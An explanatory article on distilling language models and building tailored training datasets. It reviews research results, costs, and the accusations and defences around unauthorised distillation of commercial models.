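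| Category | Logit | Clerk's label | Teacher at T = 1 | Teacher at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 6 | 1 | 0.879 | 0.547 |
| Faulty product | 4 | 0 | 0.119 | 0.331 |
| Billing | 0 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.122 |

The clerk's label marks "faulty product" and "billing" as equally wrong, but the teacher's probabilities also show that a smashed vase is much closer to a faulty product than to a billing problem. When a teacher is very confident, the probabilities of the wrong categories are so small that they barely affect training, so Hinton and colleagues raised the temperature to increase their effect.

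Training changes each of the student's logits in proportion to the gap between the student's probability and the target. If an untrained student gives each category a probability of one third, training on the clerk's label lowers the logits for "faulty product" and "billing" equally. Training on the teacher's probabilities at temperature 4 lowers the logit for "billing" but leaves the one for "faulty product" almost unchanged. The student trains at temperature 4 and afterwards runs at temperature 1.

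In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. In another trial, the researchers removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. It still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, because the large network's probabilities for other digits showed how much each one resembled a 3. The researchers got that figure after correcting the smaller network's tendency to predict "3" too rarely, and they used the test images to choose the correction.

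### Training on text the teacher wrote

A language model's categories are the tokens in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000 of them, and it computes a new probability for each one every time it writes a token. Companies that sell access to their models rarely reveal all these probabilities. Developers can instead fine-tune the student on the teacher's written answers, as if a person had written them. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) traces this method to 2016.

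Each token of the answer is one random draw from the teacher's probabilities. If the retailer asked its teacher about the smashed vase 1,000 times, about 879 answers would be "delivery", 119 "faulty product" and 2 "billing". Enough samples therefore give the same information as the probabilities, but collecting them takes many more queries. However, the method works through an ordinary chat interface, the two models need not share a vocabulary, and the text can be used to train other students later.

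### Letting the student write

A student trained on the teacher's text sees only the teacher's good beginnings, but in use it has to continue from its own words. If it makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, training hasn't covered what comes next, and more mistakes follow. Song and Zheng cite a worst-case result that if a student makes errors at a small rate ε on the teacher's text, its total error over an answer of n tokens can grow as ε × n², so doubling the answer's length could quadruple the total error.

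In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the answer and the teacher scores every token:

score = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.005, the score is log 0.01, or −4.6, and training makes the token less likely. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 essay from a company that sells model training, illustrates this with a question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student treated the question as arithmetic and didn't account for the ice melting. The phrases where it went wrong received low scores, but the final answer, which followed predictably from them, did not.

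Reinforcement learning usually gives one score for a whole attempt, while on-policy distillation scores every token, so it needs much less compute when a good teacher exists. Thinking Machines quotes a comparison by Alibaba's Qwen team, which started from a model that scored 55.0% on the 2024 AIME. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 processor-hours, and on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800.

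In its own trial, Thinking Machines raised a student model's score from 60% to 70% with an estimated 9 to 30 times less compute than it would have used to get there by training on more teacher-written text. The lower figure assumes that text already exists, so it leaves out the compute needed to generate it. Both figures rely on extrapolation, because the company trained on 400,000 examples and estimated what two million would achieve.

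On-policy distillation needs the teacher's probabilities for text that the student generated. Anyone can get these from a downloadable model, but commercial chat interfaces rarely provide them.

### Self-training and dataset distillation

In *self-training*, a model learns from its own answers rather than a stronger teacher's, usually after a verifier has picked out the correct ones. *The data black hole at the center of AI* describes reinforcement learning this way, as using compute to find good data and then training on it. Song and Zheng also describe *self-distillation*, in which the teacher is a copy of the student with extra information in its prompt, such as a worked solution. The student learns to answer like the copy without that information.

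*Dataset distillation* compresses a large dataset into a few artificial examples that train a model almost as well. Despite its name, it is unrelated to model distillation. In 2018, Tongzhou Wang and colleagues reduced 60,000 images of handwritten digits to ten artificial images that worked for training a network with known starting parameters.

| Method | Who writes the training text | What the student learns from | Access to the teacher |
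|---|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | Anyone | The teacher's probability for every option | All its probabilities |
| Teacher-written text | The teacher | The text | A chat interface |
| On-policy distillation | The student | The teacher's score for each token | Its probabilities for the student's text |
| Self-training | The student | Its own successful answers | No teacher |
| Dataset distillation | An optimisation procedure | A few artificial examples | No teacher |

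### A pipeline with yields and costs

Most distilled datasets consist of text the teacher wrote. Suppose the retailer wants a small model to read a refund request and work out how much to pay, explaining each step. It has 20,000 old requests and the correct refund for each.

| Step | What remains | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Collect old requests | 20,000 requests | Staff time |
| Remove duplicates and anything close to a test question | 15,000 requests | Under $1 |
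| Ask the teacher for four answers to each | 60,000 answers | $480 |
| Keep answers with the correct refund | 42,000 answers to 13,500 requests | Under $1 |
| Fine-tune a three-billion-parameter student, three passes | One model | $6 |

The teacher's cost is based on an assumed 500 tokens per request and 1,500 per answer, at $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written. The fine-tuning cost is based on the processor price and speed assumed earlier for training on expert records. Each surviving answer costs just over a cent. At $20 an hour and five minutes per answer, paying a clerk to write 42,000 answers would cost $70,000.

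Removing duplicates first avoids paying for answers to the same request twice. Removing near-copies of test questions prevents a student from scoring well by memorizing them.

In the example, the check on the refund discards 30% of the answers, including all four answers to 1,500 of the 15,000 requests. If the teacher's mistakes fell at random, only about 120 requests would lose all four, but mistakes cluster on difficult requests. The check therefore makes the dataset more accurate but easier. It can also let through an answer that reached the right refund by faulty reasoning.

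Some tasks, such as writing a tactful apology, have no correct answer to check against. For these, the retailer could use another model as a judge. Suppose 30% of the 60,000 answers are bad, and the judge accepts 95% of the good answers and 20% of the bad ones. It would keep 39,900 good answers and 3,600 bad ones, so about 8% of the dataset would still be bad.

*AutoSynth* (Bi, Song and colleagues, 2025) used judges to design the whole pipeline for two such tasks, explaining mathematical concepts and planning lessons. One model repeatedly revised the pipeline's instructions and code, and another wrote criteria for good examples and scored five to ten samples from each version. Human raters preferred the resulting student models' work in 40–51% of comparisons, compared with 2–5% for a baseline model and 96–99% for students trained with expert-designed pipelines. The automatic method took half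 an hour of human work instead of five to seven hours, but its results were clearly worse than the experts'.

### DeepSeek's distilled models

The best-known test of teacher-written text is in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train R1, a very large reasoning model. It then fine-tuned six smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on 800,000 examples that R1 generated, with no reinforcement learning afterwards.

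| Model | Score on the 2024 AIME |
|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 50.4% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 70.0% |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% |

OpenAI's GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, scored 9.3%. The base model still mattered, since the largest Llama model scored slightly lower than a Qwen model less than half its size.

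To test whether a small model could learn to reason without a teacher, the engineers also gave the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model over 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science.

| Test | Reinforcement learning | Distillation from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500, mathematics | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate science | 55.0% | 62.1% |
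| LiveCodeBench, programming | 40.2% | 57.2% |

With the architecture fixed, better training text made a large difference. But that text existed only because DeepSeek had found a training method that worked and paid for the compute to apply it to a much larger model, a cost the comparison leaves out. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that further progress may still need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

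### Which steps of the pipeline mattered

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments for *OpenThoughts* to find out what makes a distilled dataset good. In each experiment they changed one step in making the dataset. They then generated 31,600 questions with answers, fine-tuned the same seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on them and averaged its scores on eight tests of mathematics, programming and science.

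| Choice | Higher average score | Lower average score |
|---|---|---|
| Source of programming questions | Best source: 38.8 | Worst source: 21.6 |
| Number of programming sources mixed | Two: 41.3 | Sixteen: 36.4 |
| Answers per science question | Sixteen: 36.2 | One: 35.0 |
| Mathematics answers to keep | A random half: 41.6 | Those a GPT model verified: 40.0 |

The choice of questions made the most difference. Good sources helped, and keeping only questions that a model rated as difficult or answered at length also added roughly four to six points in programming and mathematics. Variety among the questions mattered less than the researchers expected. With the size of the dataset fixed, using sixteen answers per question left room for far fewer questions, but the student model did at least as well.

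Checking the answers brought no significant gain in any subject. One likely reason is that it removes the hardest questions, where a long attempt may contain useful reasoning even if the final answer is wrong. This may not apply to the retailer's refunds, where a wrong answer may teach the model a wrong rule. The researchers also fixed the best option at each step before moving to the next, so they could have missed options that work only in combination.

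Their final dataset had 1.2 million examples, with answers from a teacher that was weaker than R1 on several benchmarks but produced better students. The seven-billion-parameter model trained on it averaged 55.3 on twelve tests, compared with 42.9 for DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. The whole gap can't be attributed to the pipeline, because the starting models differed and the new dataset was 50% larger than DeepSeek's. The gain extended to tests the researchers had set aside, including the 2025 AIME, where the new model scored 53.3% and DeepSeek's scored 38.0%.

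### Writing examples for the student's current weaknesses

These pipelines finish the dataset before the student starts learning. Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, let the student's progress decide what the teacher writes next. Their procedure repeats five steps:

1. The student answers a set of existing questions.
2. A program measures how uncertain the student was about each answer.
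3. The program picks the 1,000 questions with the greatest uncertainty.
4. The teacher writes a new question modelled on each, with a worked solution.
5. The researchers train a fresh copy of the student on all the new examples so far.

In the baseline, the 1,000 questions were picked at random, which amounts to generating a fixed dataset. Across four mathematical and logical tasks, each with a different student, the student needed 33% to 100% more examples from the fixed dataset to match its performance with the best selection method. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of selection, because the best method differed between tasks and a practitioner would have to choose one in advance.

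The student's uncertainty was the best guide overall. Asking the teacher to judge the student's answers used far more of the teacher's time and worked no better. A separate scoring model did worse than random choice on a number puzzle, partly because it gave long answers higher scores. A batch of harder questions led the teacher to write harder examples on average, though a single hard question did not reliably lead to another.

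Tailoring the dataset to the student reduces the number of examples needed from the teacher, which matters most when the teacher is expensive to run. However, retraining the student after each round takes extra compute, and a dataset aimed at one student's weaknesses may suit another less well.

On-policy distillation applies the same idea to individual tokens, and much of the newer work that Song and Zheng survey is aimed at improving it. A low score marks a token as bad but doesn't identify a better one. A 2026 method called AOPD therefore also gives the student the teacher's preferred alternatives wherever the score isn't positive. Other methods combine several specialist teachers, though the student doesn't automatically keep all their strengths.

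Thinking Machines tested how few questions on-policy distillation needs. It trained a student model on its own 5,120 attempts at a single calculus problem, with a teacher model scoring every token. The student came close to the teacher's score on the AIME. Both started from the same base model, and the teacher had only been trained further with reinforcement learning, so the student had relatively little to learn.

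### Whether a student can pass its teacher

Matching probabilities and on-policy distillation both train the student to copy the teacher exactly, since the penalty is zero when their probabilities are equal. The student can still outperform the teacher, as *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023), by Agarwal and colleagues, shows with two models of the same size and design. The teacher, fine-tuned on school mathematics, scored 20.5% on a test, and the student began at 14.4%. After distillation, the student scored higher than the teacher, especially when it had learned from its own attempts.

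A verifier offers a more dependable way to do this. R1 solves 79.8% of the 2024 AIME problems in a typical attempt, but with 64 attempts at each problem, it solves 90.0% of them at least once. If a verifier keeps only the successful attempts at similar practice problems, the student will train on correct solutions to problems that R1 usually gets wrong. But OpenThoughts found no gain from filtering answers, so this advantage may be small in practice.

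Reinforcement learning can improve the student once further distillation no longer helps. Two teams applied it to DeepSeek's distilled seven-billion-parameter model, which averaged 42.9 in tests by Guha and colleagues. The resulting models averaged 52.9 and 51.6. The better one scored 71.0% on the 2024 AIME, below R1 but close to the distilled 32-billion-parameter model.

### The older finding that students copy style

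For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned open models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the fine-tuned models' outputs to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. On targeted tests, however, the models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training data covered heavily. They had learned to sound confident and well organised. The researchers advised developers to improve base models rather than imitate proprietary ones.

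The results from DeepSeek and OpenThoughts rule out the broad reading of this warning, because a student model can't solve competition problems just by copying a confident style. The results do fit the warning's exception, since both datasets cover mathematics and programming heavily. Reasoning models also write out their intermediate steps, so a student can copy the method as well as the answer. The advice about base models has held up too, since LIMO's examples helped an older Qwen model far less than a newer one.

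Distillation seems to teach skills better than facts. Guha and colleagues tested their final model on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test of specialist knowledge. It scored 10.2%, while the model they started from scored 12.7%. Both scores may be close to guessing, but the model showed none of the large gains it made in mathematics. This isn't surprising, because the 1.2 million worked problems it was trained on contain few of the facts that such an exam requires.

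### Training repeatedly on a model's own output

Distillation normally uses a fixed teacher, but models can also be trained in a chain, each learning from the output of the one before. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of small language models this way, starting from Wikipedia text. Successive models got worse at predicting real text, a decline the researchers called *model collapse*.

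Rare material disappears first. Suppose 1% of the retailer's complaints concern missing screws, and each new model learns from 100 complaints that the previous one wrote. The chance that none of the 100 mentions missing screws is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If that happens, the next model will have no examples of the subject, and later models can't recover it. With 1,000 complaints per generation the chance is about 1 in 23,000, so larger samples delay the loss. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, also in 2024, found that adding the model's text to the original data, instead of replacing that data, prevented collapse in their experiments.

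A single round of training a model on its own answers can make it worse. Thinking Machines sampled answers from a Qwen model and fine-tuned the same model on them, which in theory should have changed nothing. The model got worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate. The company attributes this to slight random differences between each small batch and the model's average behaviour, which push the model away from where it started.

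Yet R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, also learned only from its own attempts, and its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A verifier marked each attempt right or wrong, which gave the model information it didn't already have. Training a model repeatedly on its own output is dangerous mainly when nothing outside the model corrects that output.

### Accusations of unauthorised distillation

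Laboratories agree that distilling one's own models is legitimate. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) says so and adds that leading laboratories do it routinely to make cheaper versions of their models. But it accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of breaching Anthropic's terms by collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It argues that the resulting models are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards against uses such as developing biological weapons.

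In September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a wider accusation in a joint advisory. They also named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and put the total at billions of tokens since late 2024. They call distillation the core of these companies' AI strategy and say that DeepSeek used it to train V3 and R1. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary on a news aggregator, attributes 151 million exchanges to one Alibaba operation.

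DeepSeek had addressed part of this in 2025, in the supplement to its R1 paper in *Nature*, where it wrote that some web pages in V3's pretraining data contained answers from OpenAI's models, but that it had not deliberately included such text in the last phase of pretraining. The R1 paper also describes reinforcement learning on a Qwen model released in August 2024, before any reasoning model was public. After this training, the model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the version fine-tuned to follow instructions. The experiment shows that reasoning can develop without copying another company's reasoning model, but it can't show how DeepSeek trained R1. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that the Chinese government threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain China's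 AI models.

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and the agencies work for a government that competes with China. Even if every count of exchanges is right, the counts measure how much text the companies took, not how much their models improved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures do not quantify distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. Measuring the effect directly would require training a model with and without the disputed text, which only the accused companies can do.

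### Whether distillation explains how quickly laggards catch up

Dwarkesh Patel treats distillation as evidence that data drives AI progress. He cites an estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by only four months. He argues that a competitor can collect data by querying a public interface, but can't get training settings, tricks or small architectural improvements that way. If those drove most of the progress, catching up would be harder than it is.

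The first part of the argument is sound, since DeepSeek's students show how much a smaller model can gain from text alone. Distillation can also take very little compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of its training compute. But the accusations involve far too little text to replace pretraining. Even 10 billion tokens would be only 0.1% of a 10-trillion-token dataset, so a follower still has to build or download a good base model. Distillation better explains how followers catch up on skills that developers add after pretraining, such as reasoning and using tools.

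The second part is weaker, because training methods spread by other routes. The R1 paper gives the learning rate, the number of attempts per question and the number of training steps. Anyone who downloads an open model can inspect its architecture, and researchers who change jobs take what they know with them. Epoch AI's essay notes that if new methods are easy to replicate, other laboratories will catch up soon after a breakthrough. One would therefore expect a short lag whether progress comes from data or from methods.

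If someone thinks a four-month lag had an 80% chance if data drives progress and a 50% chance if methods do, observing the lag should raise their confidence in data from 50% to only about 62%. The lag may also understate the real gap, because it compares only released models and because distillation may improve benchmark scores more than performance on unfamiliar work.

A deeper problem with using distillation as evidence that data is the binding constraint is that the data comes from a stronger model. DeepSeek needed a large base model, a training method and a great deal of compute to produce R1's solutions. Training on those solutions spares a student most of that work, but it doesn't show which of these inputs mattered most to R1, or which one limits the leading laboratory, which has no stronger model to copy.

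Cutting off the supply of distillation data would be a better test. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, says early evidence suggests that new defences have reduced the data distillers collect from Claude by around 90% to 99%. If that data was helping followers keep up, companies that relied on it should start to fall behind. The test is imperfect, because they could turn to GPT, Gemini or Grok, or buy records of other people's conversations, which Martindale describes as harder to stop. If they did fall behind, that would show that Claude's outputs had been valuable to them, but not whether Anthropic had made Claude good through better data or better methods.

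## Datasets built for one person or organisation

Distillation passes on what a teacher model has already learned. No teacher has learned the contents of a company's internal files or how one person writes to a landlord. To teach a model such things, a developer needs a *tailored dataset*, built for one person, author or organisation and usually drawn from their own records.

A tailored dataset can teach a model facts, a style, preferences or a way of working. This often requires no training, because a model can also use what it reads in the prompt. In *retrieval*, a program searches an archive for passages relevant to each request and adds them to the prompt. With a *stored memory*, the program keeps notes from earlier conversations and adds those. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) also describes written profiles, in which a model summarises a user's preferences and habits. None of these methods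 changes the model's parameters, so the user can correct or delete an entry immediately.

| What to teach | Example | Without training | When training may help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | The refund limit for furniture | Retrieve the current policy | The archive is long and staff query it constantly |
| Style | How the owner answers an angry customer | Show several past replies | The model keeps slipping back into its own manner |
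| Preferences | Which product descriptions the owner approves | Store a written profile | Many past choices follow a pattern nobody can put into words |
| Way of working | The order in which clerks check a claim | Put the procedure in the prompt | The task has a strict format and comes up very often |

*Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (Deng, 2026) compares retrieval with training on the same personal histories. To test facts, Deng used 50 invented users, each with a 30-turn conversation, and trained an *adapter*, a small set of extra parameters, on each user's history. Some questions were about things the user had never mentioned, such as a peanut allergy. On 99.0% of these, the model using retrieval correctly answered that the subject had not come up. The adapted models did so on 8.7% and otherwise made something up. Telling them to admit ignorance raised their figure to 53.3%.

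Retrieval's score is partly due to excessive caution, since it answered only 35.3% of the questions about facts in the history. The adapters answered 56.3% or 73.7% of those questions, depending on which of the paper's two figures is right. Each history was also short enough to fit whole in a prompt, but the main comparison did not include that option.

To test style, Deng measured how well each system predicted the next words of 50 real writers of short fiction. With a Qwen model, adding an adapter raised the probability of the writer's actual next token to about 1.6 times its original value on average, compared with 1.06 times for retrieval. The adapters' advantage disappeared with a Llama model.

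### Fine-tuning on one author's books

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, ran a larger test of style with human judges. They chose 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, and recruited 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. Each writer received 20 excerpts by an author, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of another passage. The writers then had to write that passage as the author might have, in up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same material as a prompt.

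For each of 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on that author's complete works. They bought the e-books, cut them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each. They then trained the model to reproduce each excerpt from its description. The training data excluded the test passages.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. When judging style, they could also see the author's original.

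| Judges and question | AI's share of wins, prompted | AI's share of wins, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, style | 29% (odds ratio 0.16) | 74% (8.16) |
| Trained writers, quality | 27% (0.13) | 58% (1.87) |
| General readers, style | 51% (1.06) | 80% (16.65) |
| General readers, quality | 57% (1.82) | 70% (5.42) |

The paper reports odds ratios, which make the results look more extreme than the shares of comparisons won. If the AI passage wins with probability p, the odds ratio is the odds of choosing it, p/(1 − p), divided by the odds of choosing the human one, (1 − p)/p, which equals (p/(1 − p))². Winning 74% of comparisons therefore gives an odds ratio of about 8. The shares for prompted models in the table come from reversing this formula.

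Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words with it cost between $25 and $276 per author, with a median of $81. The trained writers would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length, but the AI cost excludes the work of turning raw passages into a book.

The amount of an author's work available did not predict how often readers preferred the AI, even though one author had published two books and another had 22 available. Having some of an author's writing clearly helped, but within this range an additional book added almost nothing.

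Part of the gain in quality may have little to do with the individual author. A detector identified 97% of the prompted passages as AI-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and the trained writers had disliked prompted passages partly for their clichés. Training on any good published prose might remove these signs of AI writing. Fine-tuning on a different author's books would have tested this, but the experiment did not include that condition.

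The two columns differ in more than training. The prompted passages came from three models and covered all 50 authors, while the fine-tuned ones came from GPT-4o and covered 30. The researchers regenerated fine-tuned passages that copied text or left out content, and had GPT-4o correct errors and inconsistencies. The human competitors were talented students imitating someone else, so the result doesn't show that readers would prefer the AI's writing to Rushdie's own. It also doesn't show that a model can plan a novel, because each passage followed a summary of something the imitated author had already written. All the models date from 2024, and a current model with several whole books in its prompt might not need fine-tuning.

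### Turning a small archive into training data

Facts in a private archive are harder to teach than a style, because each may appear only once. Language models typically must be trained on a fact hundreds or thousands of times, in different wordings, before they can use it reliably.

In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) therefore used a model to write the missing variety. Their method, EntiGraph, asks GPT-4 to list the people, places and ideas in a document, then to explain how they are related in that document, taking two or three at a time. From 265 articles and short books totalling 1.3 million tokens, the researchers generated 455 million tokens, which would cost about $2,300 at the price assumed earlier for a teacher's output. They trained Llama 3 8B on this text and tested it on four-choice questions about the articles.

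| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B without the articles | 39.5% |
| The same model after EntiGraph training | 56.2% |
| Llama 3 8B with retrieval | 60.4% |
| EntiGraph training and retrieval together | 62.6% |
| GPT-4 without the articles | 51.3% |
| GPT-4 with the right article in the prompt | 86.1% |

Training on the original articles alone made the model worse. Training on paraphrases helped much less than EntiGraph, and its benefit grew slowly with the number of paraphrases.

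Yang and colleagues explain the gain with a simplified model. Suppose the retailer's files mention in one place that a vase comes from a certain supplier, and in another that this supplier pays for breakages. A model trained on the files may learn both facts without connecting them. EntiGraph writes the connection out. Let p be the share of connections that the documents state directly, C the share that a reader could work out from them, and a the chance that one generated text supplies a particular missing connection. After t texts, the model knows a share of roughly

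p + C × (1 − (1 − a)^t)

The full version lets *a* vary between connections. In both versions, knowledge levels off at *p* + *C*, because generated text cannot add facts that do not follow from the documents.

EntiGraph training achieved 80% of the gain from retrieval, but added only 2.2 points when combined with retrieval. Changing the model made a much larger difference. Retrieval found the right article for 99.6% of the questions, so most of Llama's remaining mistakes came from failing to use the retrieved text. An organisation with these documents would have got better results by giving them to GPT-4 than by training Llama on them.

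Training can still save money when people keep asking about the same long document. As a transformer processes a prompt, it stores information about every token in a *cache*. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters needs 84 gigabytes of memory to cache 128,000 tokens. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) replaced this cache with a much smaller one, trained in advance, and left the model unchanged.

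They first trained the small cache to predict the document's text. It could then reproduce the document perfectly but did badly on other questions. They then had the model generate conversations with itself about one part of the document at a time, including questions, summaries and comparisons. They trained the small cache on these conversations by self-distillation, with the relevant text in the teacher's prompt.

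On documents of 100,000 to 484,000 tokens, the trained caches matched the quality of putting the text in the prompt while using 38.6 times less memory. This let each processor generate 26.4 times as many tokens per second when serving many users. In one test, a Llama model had to translate from Kalamang, a language with few speakers, using a textbook too long for its prompt. The trained cache scored 11.0 points higher on a 100-point scale than a prompt containing the first 130,000 tokens, but only equalled a prompt containing a well-chosen selection. The method suits a law firm that will ask thousands of questions about one set of contracts. It would be a poor choice for a price list that changes every day, because each change requires more training.

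### Small adapters for each user

A company with a million users can't store a million copies of a large model. Adapters make personal training cheaper by adding a correction to parameters that everyone shares. In LoRA, the most common kind, a grid of parameters W becomes

W + B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. B can have 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A can have 8 rows and 4,096 columns, so together they contain 65,536 numbers. Correcting 64 such grids takes 4.19 million numbers per user.

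*Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) compares private adapters of this size with several alternatives on LaMP, a benchmark that tests whether a model can use a person's history to predict that person's choices or imitate their writing. The table covers three of the paper's six LaMP tasks.

| Method | Movie tags correct | News categories correct | Average error in star ratings |
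|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 2 7B | 3.2% | 35.5% | 1.34 |
| Training on other users' data | 47.0% | 78.3% | 0.22 |
| The same, with retrieval from the user's history | 55.2% | 81.7% | 0.22 |
| The same, with a private adapter | 61.9% | 80.1% | 0.18 |
| Sui and colleagues' method | 64.5% | 82.2% | 0.15 |

By far the largest improvement came from other people's data. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) uses the same kind of baseline, one adapter trained on all users. If a private adapter can't beat that baseline, it has learned the task but nothing useful about the person.

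Sui and colleagues also found that private adapters largely duplicate one another. A small set of patterns learned from some users' adapters captured 54–68% of the changes in other users' adapters. Their method therefore trains a bank of 32 shared components. It uses a user's history to identify the relevant components and the current request to decide how to combine four of them, then makes a final correction with eight numbers private to that user. Without that correction, the method still got 63.4% of the movie tags right. With random components instead of those chosen from the history, it got 49.7%. The history was useful mainly for selecting what the model had already learned from other people.

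These results favour the researchers' own method and rely on a model from 2023. A recent model would probably be able to tag movies without further training, which would shrink the gains. Private adapters can also fail badly. In Deng's test on LaMP's star ratings, they were right 31.5% of the time, while always guessing the most common rating would have been right 59.5% of the time.

### Drafting emails from 300 old ones

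According to *PersonaMail* (2026), people who want email drafts in their own style usually ask Google's Gemini for a draft and edit it in Gmail, while specialised tools offer settings such as "formal" and "friendly". In *Panza* (2024), Nicolicioiu, Iofinova and colleagues instead fine-tuned small models on people's own emails, including one volunteer's 301 emails.

The person would start by removing automatic replies, quoted text from other people and messages that a colleague drafted. If 250 emails remain, the latest 50 can be the test set and the other 200 the training data. Splitting by date imitates real use, since the assistant will write future emails. Each conversation should stay on one side of the split, or the model could score well by repeating phrases from an earlier reply.

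The 200 emails had no instructions paired with them, so Nicolicioiu and colleagues had a language model write one that could have produced each email, such as a request to thank Jeannie for the monitor and ask for access to the conference room. They then trained the model to turn each instruction into the real email. The instruction has to include every fact the email needs, because if an email proposes meeting at 11:30 and the instruction mentions no time, the model learns to make up times.

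A model could also generate more emails, but they would tend to have the generic style the person wants to avoid. Adding data can also lower performance on ordinary tasks. In *Learning from Generalization Patterns*, Song, Razdan and colleagues (2025) started with 300 examples each of several question-answering, reasoning and mathematics tasks. Adding general variations lowered the scores by an average of 3.1%, while additions aimed at mistakes the model had made on separate validation examples raised them by 16.5%. For the emails, this would mean looking for a gap, such as a lack of polite refusals, and writing a few by hand. More data may not be necessary. In the *Panza* experiments, 75 to 100 emails were enough to match the wording of real emails about as well as the full training set did, although the match in overall style kept improving with more emails.

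After several passes over 200 emails, the model may memorise a door code or a friend's diagnosis and put it in a draft to someone else. The person should delete such details or replace them with invented ones before training. One way to test for leaks is to plant a fake door code in a few training emails and see whether any of several thousand drafts contains it. Fine-tuning can also make a model reproduce text from its pretraining data. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that training models on one novelist's books made them reproduce long passages from other authors' copyrighted books.

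The trained model then has to beat the simpler option of showing a leading model ten relevant emails and asking it to copy their style. Both models would write drafts for the 50 test instructions, and the person would choose the better draft in each pair without knowing which model wrote it. If the two were equally good, one of them would win 33 or more times only about 3% of the time, so a narrower win would be weak evidence of a difference. At 150 tokens per email and $1 per million tokens, including ten examples adds $0.0015 to the cost of a draft, or about $5.50 a year at ten drafts a day, which is too little to justify training a model.

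The published evidence favours training, but the comparisons are imperfect. Nicolicioiu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the entire email history of the volunteer with 301 emails. On a measure of shared word sequences, its drafts scored 0.24 and the fine-tuned model's scored 0.31. On a 0-to-1 measure of similarity in style, the scores were 0.009 and 0.96. The prompt may partly explain that wide gap. In the researchers' retrieval tests, the text introducing the old emails told the model to extract relevant information from them rather than to imitate them. Six volunteers also rated drafts for usefulness from 1 to 3, giving the best fine-tuned version an average of 2.65 and a prompted model 2.10. But that prompted model was a small Llama, so no human raters compared the fine-tuned drafts with GPT-4o's.

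### Reasons for caution

A better general model may erase the gain from training, so the person should repeat the comparison with the ten-email prompt whenever a new model comes out. The training pairs and test emails can be reused with any later model, but a new adapter has to be trained because each one fits only the model it was made for.

People's tastes change as well. A model trained on emails from two years ago will keep writing as the person did then, whereas retrieval can favour recent messages. If the model is retrained on newer emails and it drafted many of them, it would be learning from its own output. To avoid this, the person would need to label those drafts and leave out any they had barely edited.

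Consent is difficult because an email archive contains other people's details. If a correspondent asks for a message to be removed, deleting it from a retrieval archive is easy, but removing its influence from trained parameters usually means retraining. That is manageable for one person's adapter, since Nicolicioiu and colleagues usually trained one in under an hour on a single processor. They could also keep the emails on the owner's computer.

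The trained model is sensitive because it can impersonate its owner. In a small test, people judged emails attributed to someone they knew. They found 24% of the real emails suspicious, compared with 32% of those written by a model trained on only 75 emails. Anyone who has received that many messages from a person could build such a model.

The main legal question for published books is copyright. American law protects an author's words but not their style. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that training on one author's books to imitate that author should still not count as fair use, because the results could compete with the books. The US Copyright Office takes this kind of harm seriously but calls it "uncharted territory". In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a 2025 case about training on books, the judge accepted the theory in principle but ruled for Meta.

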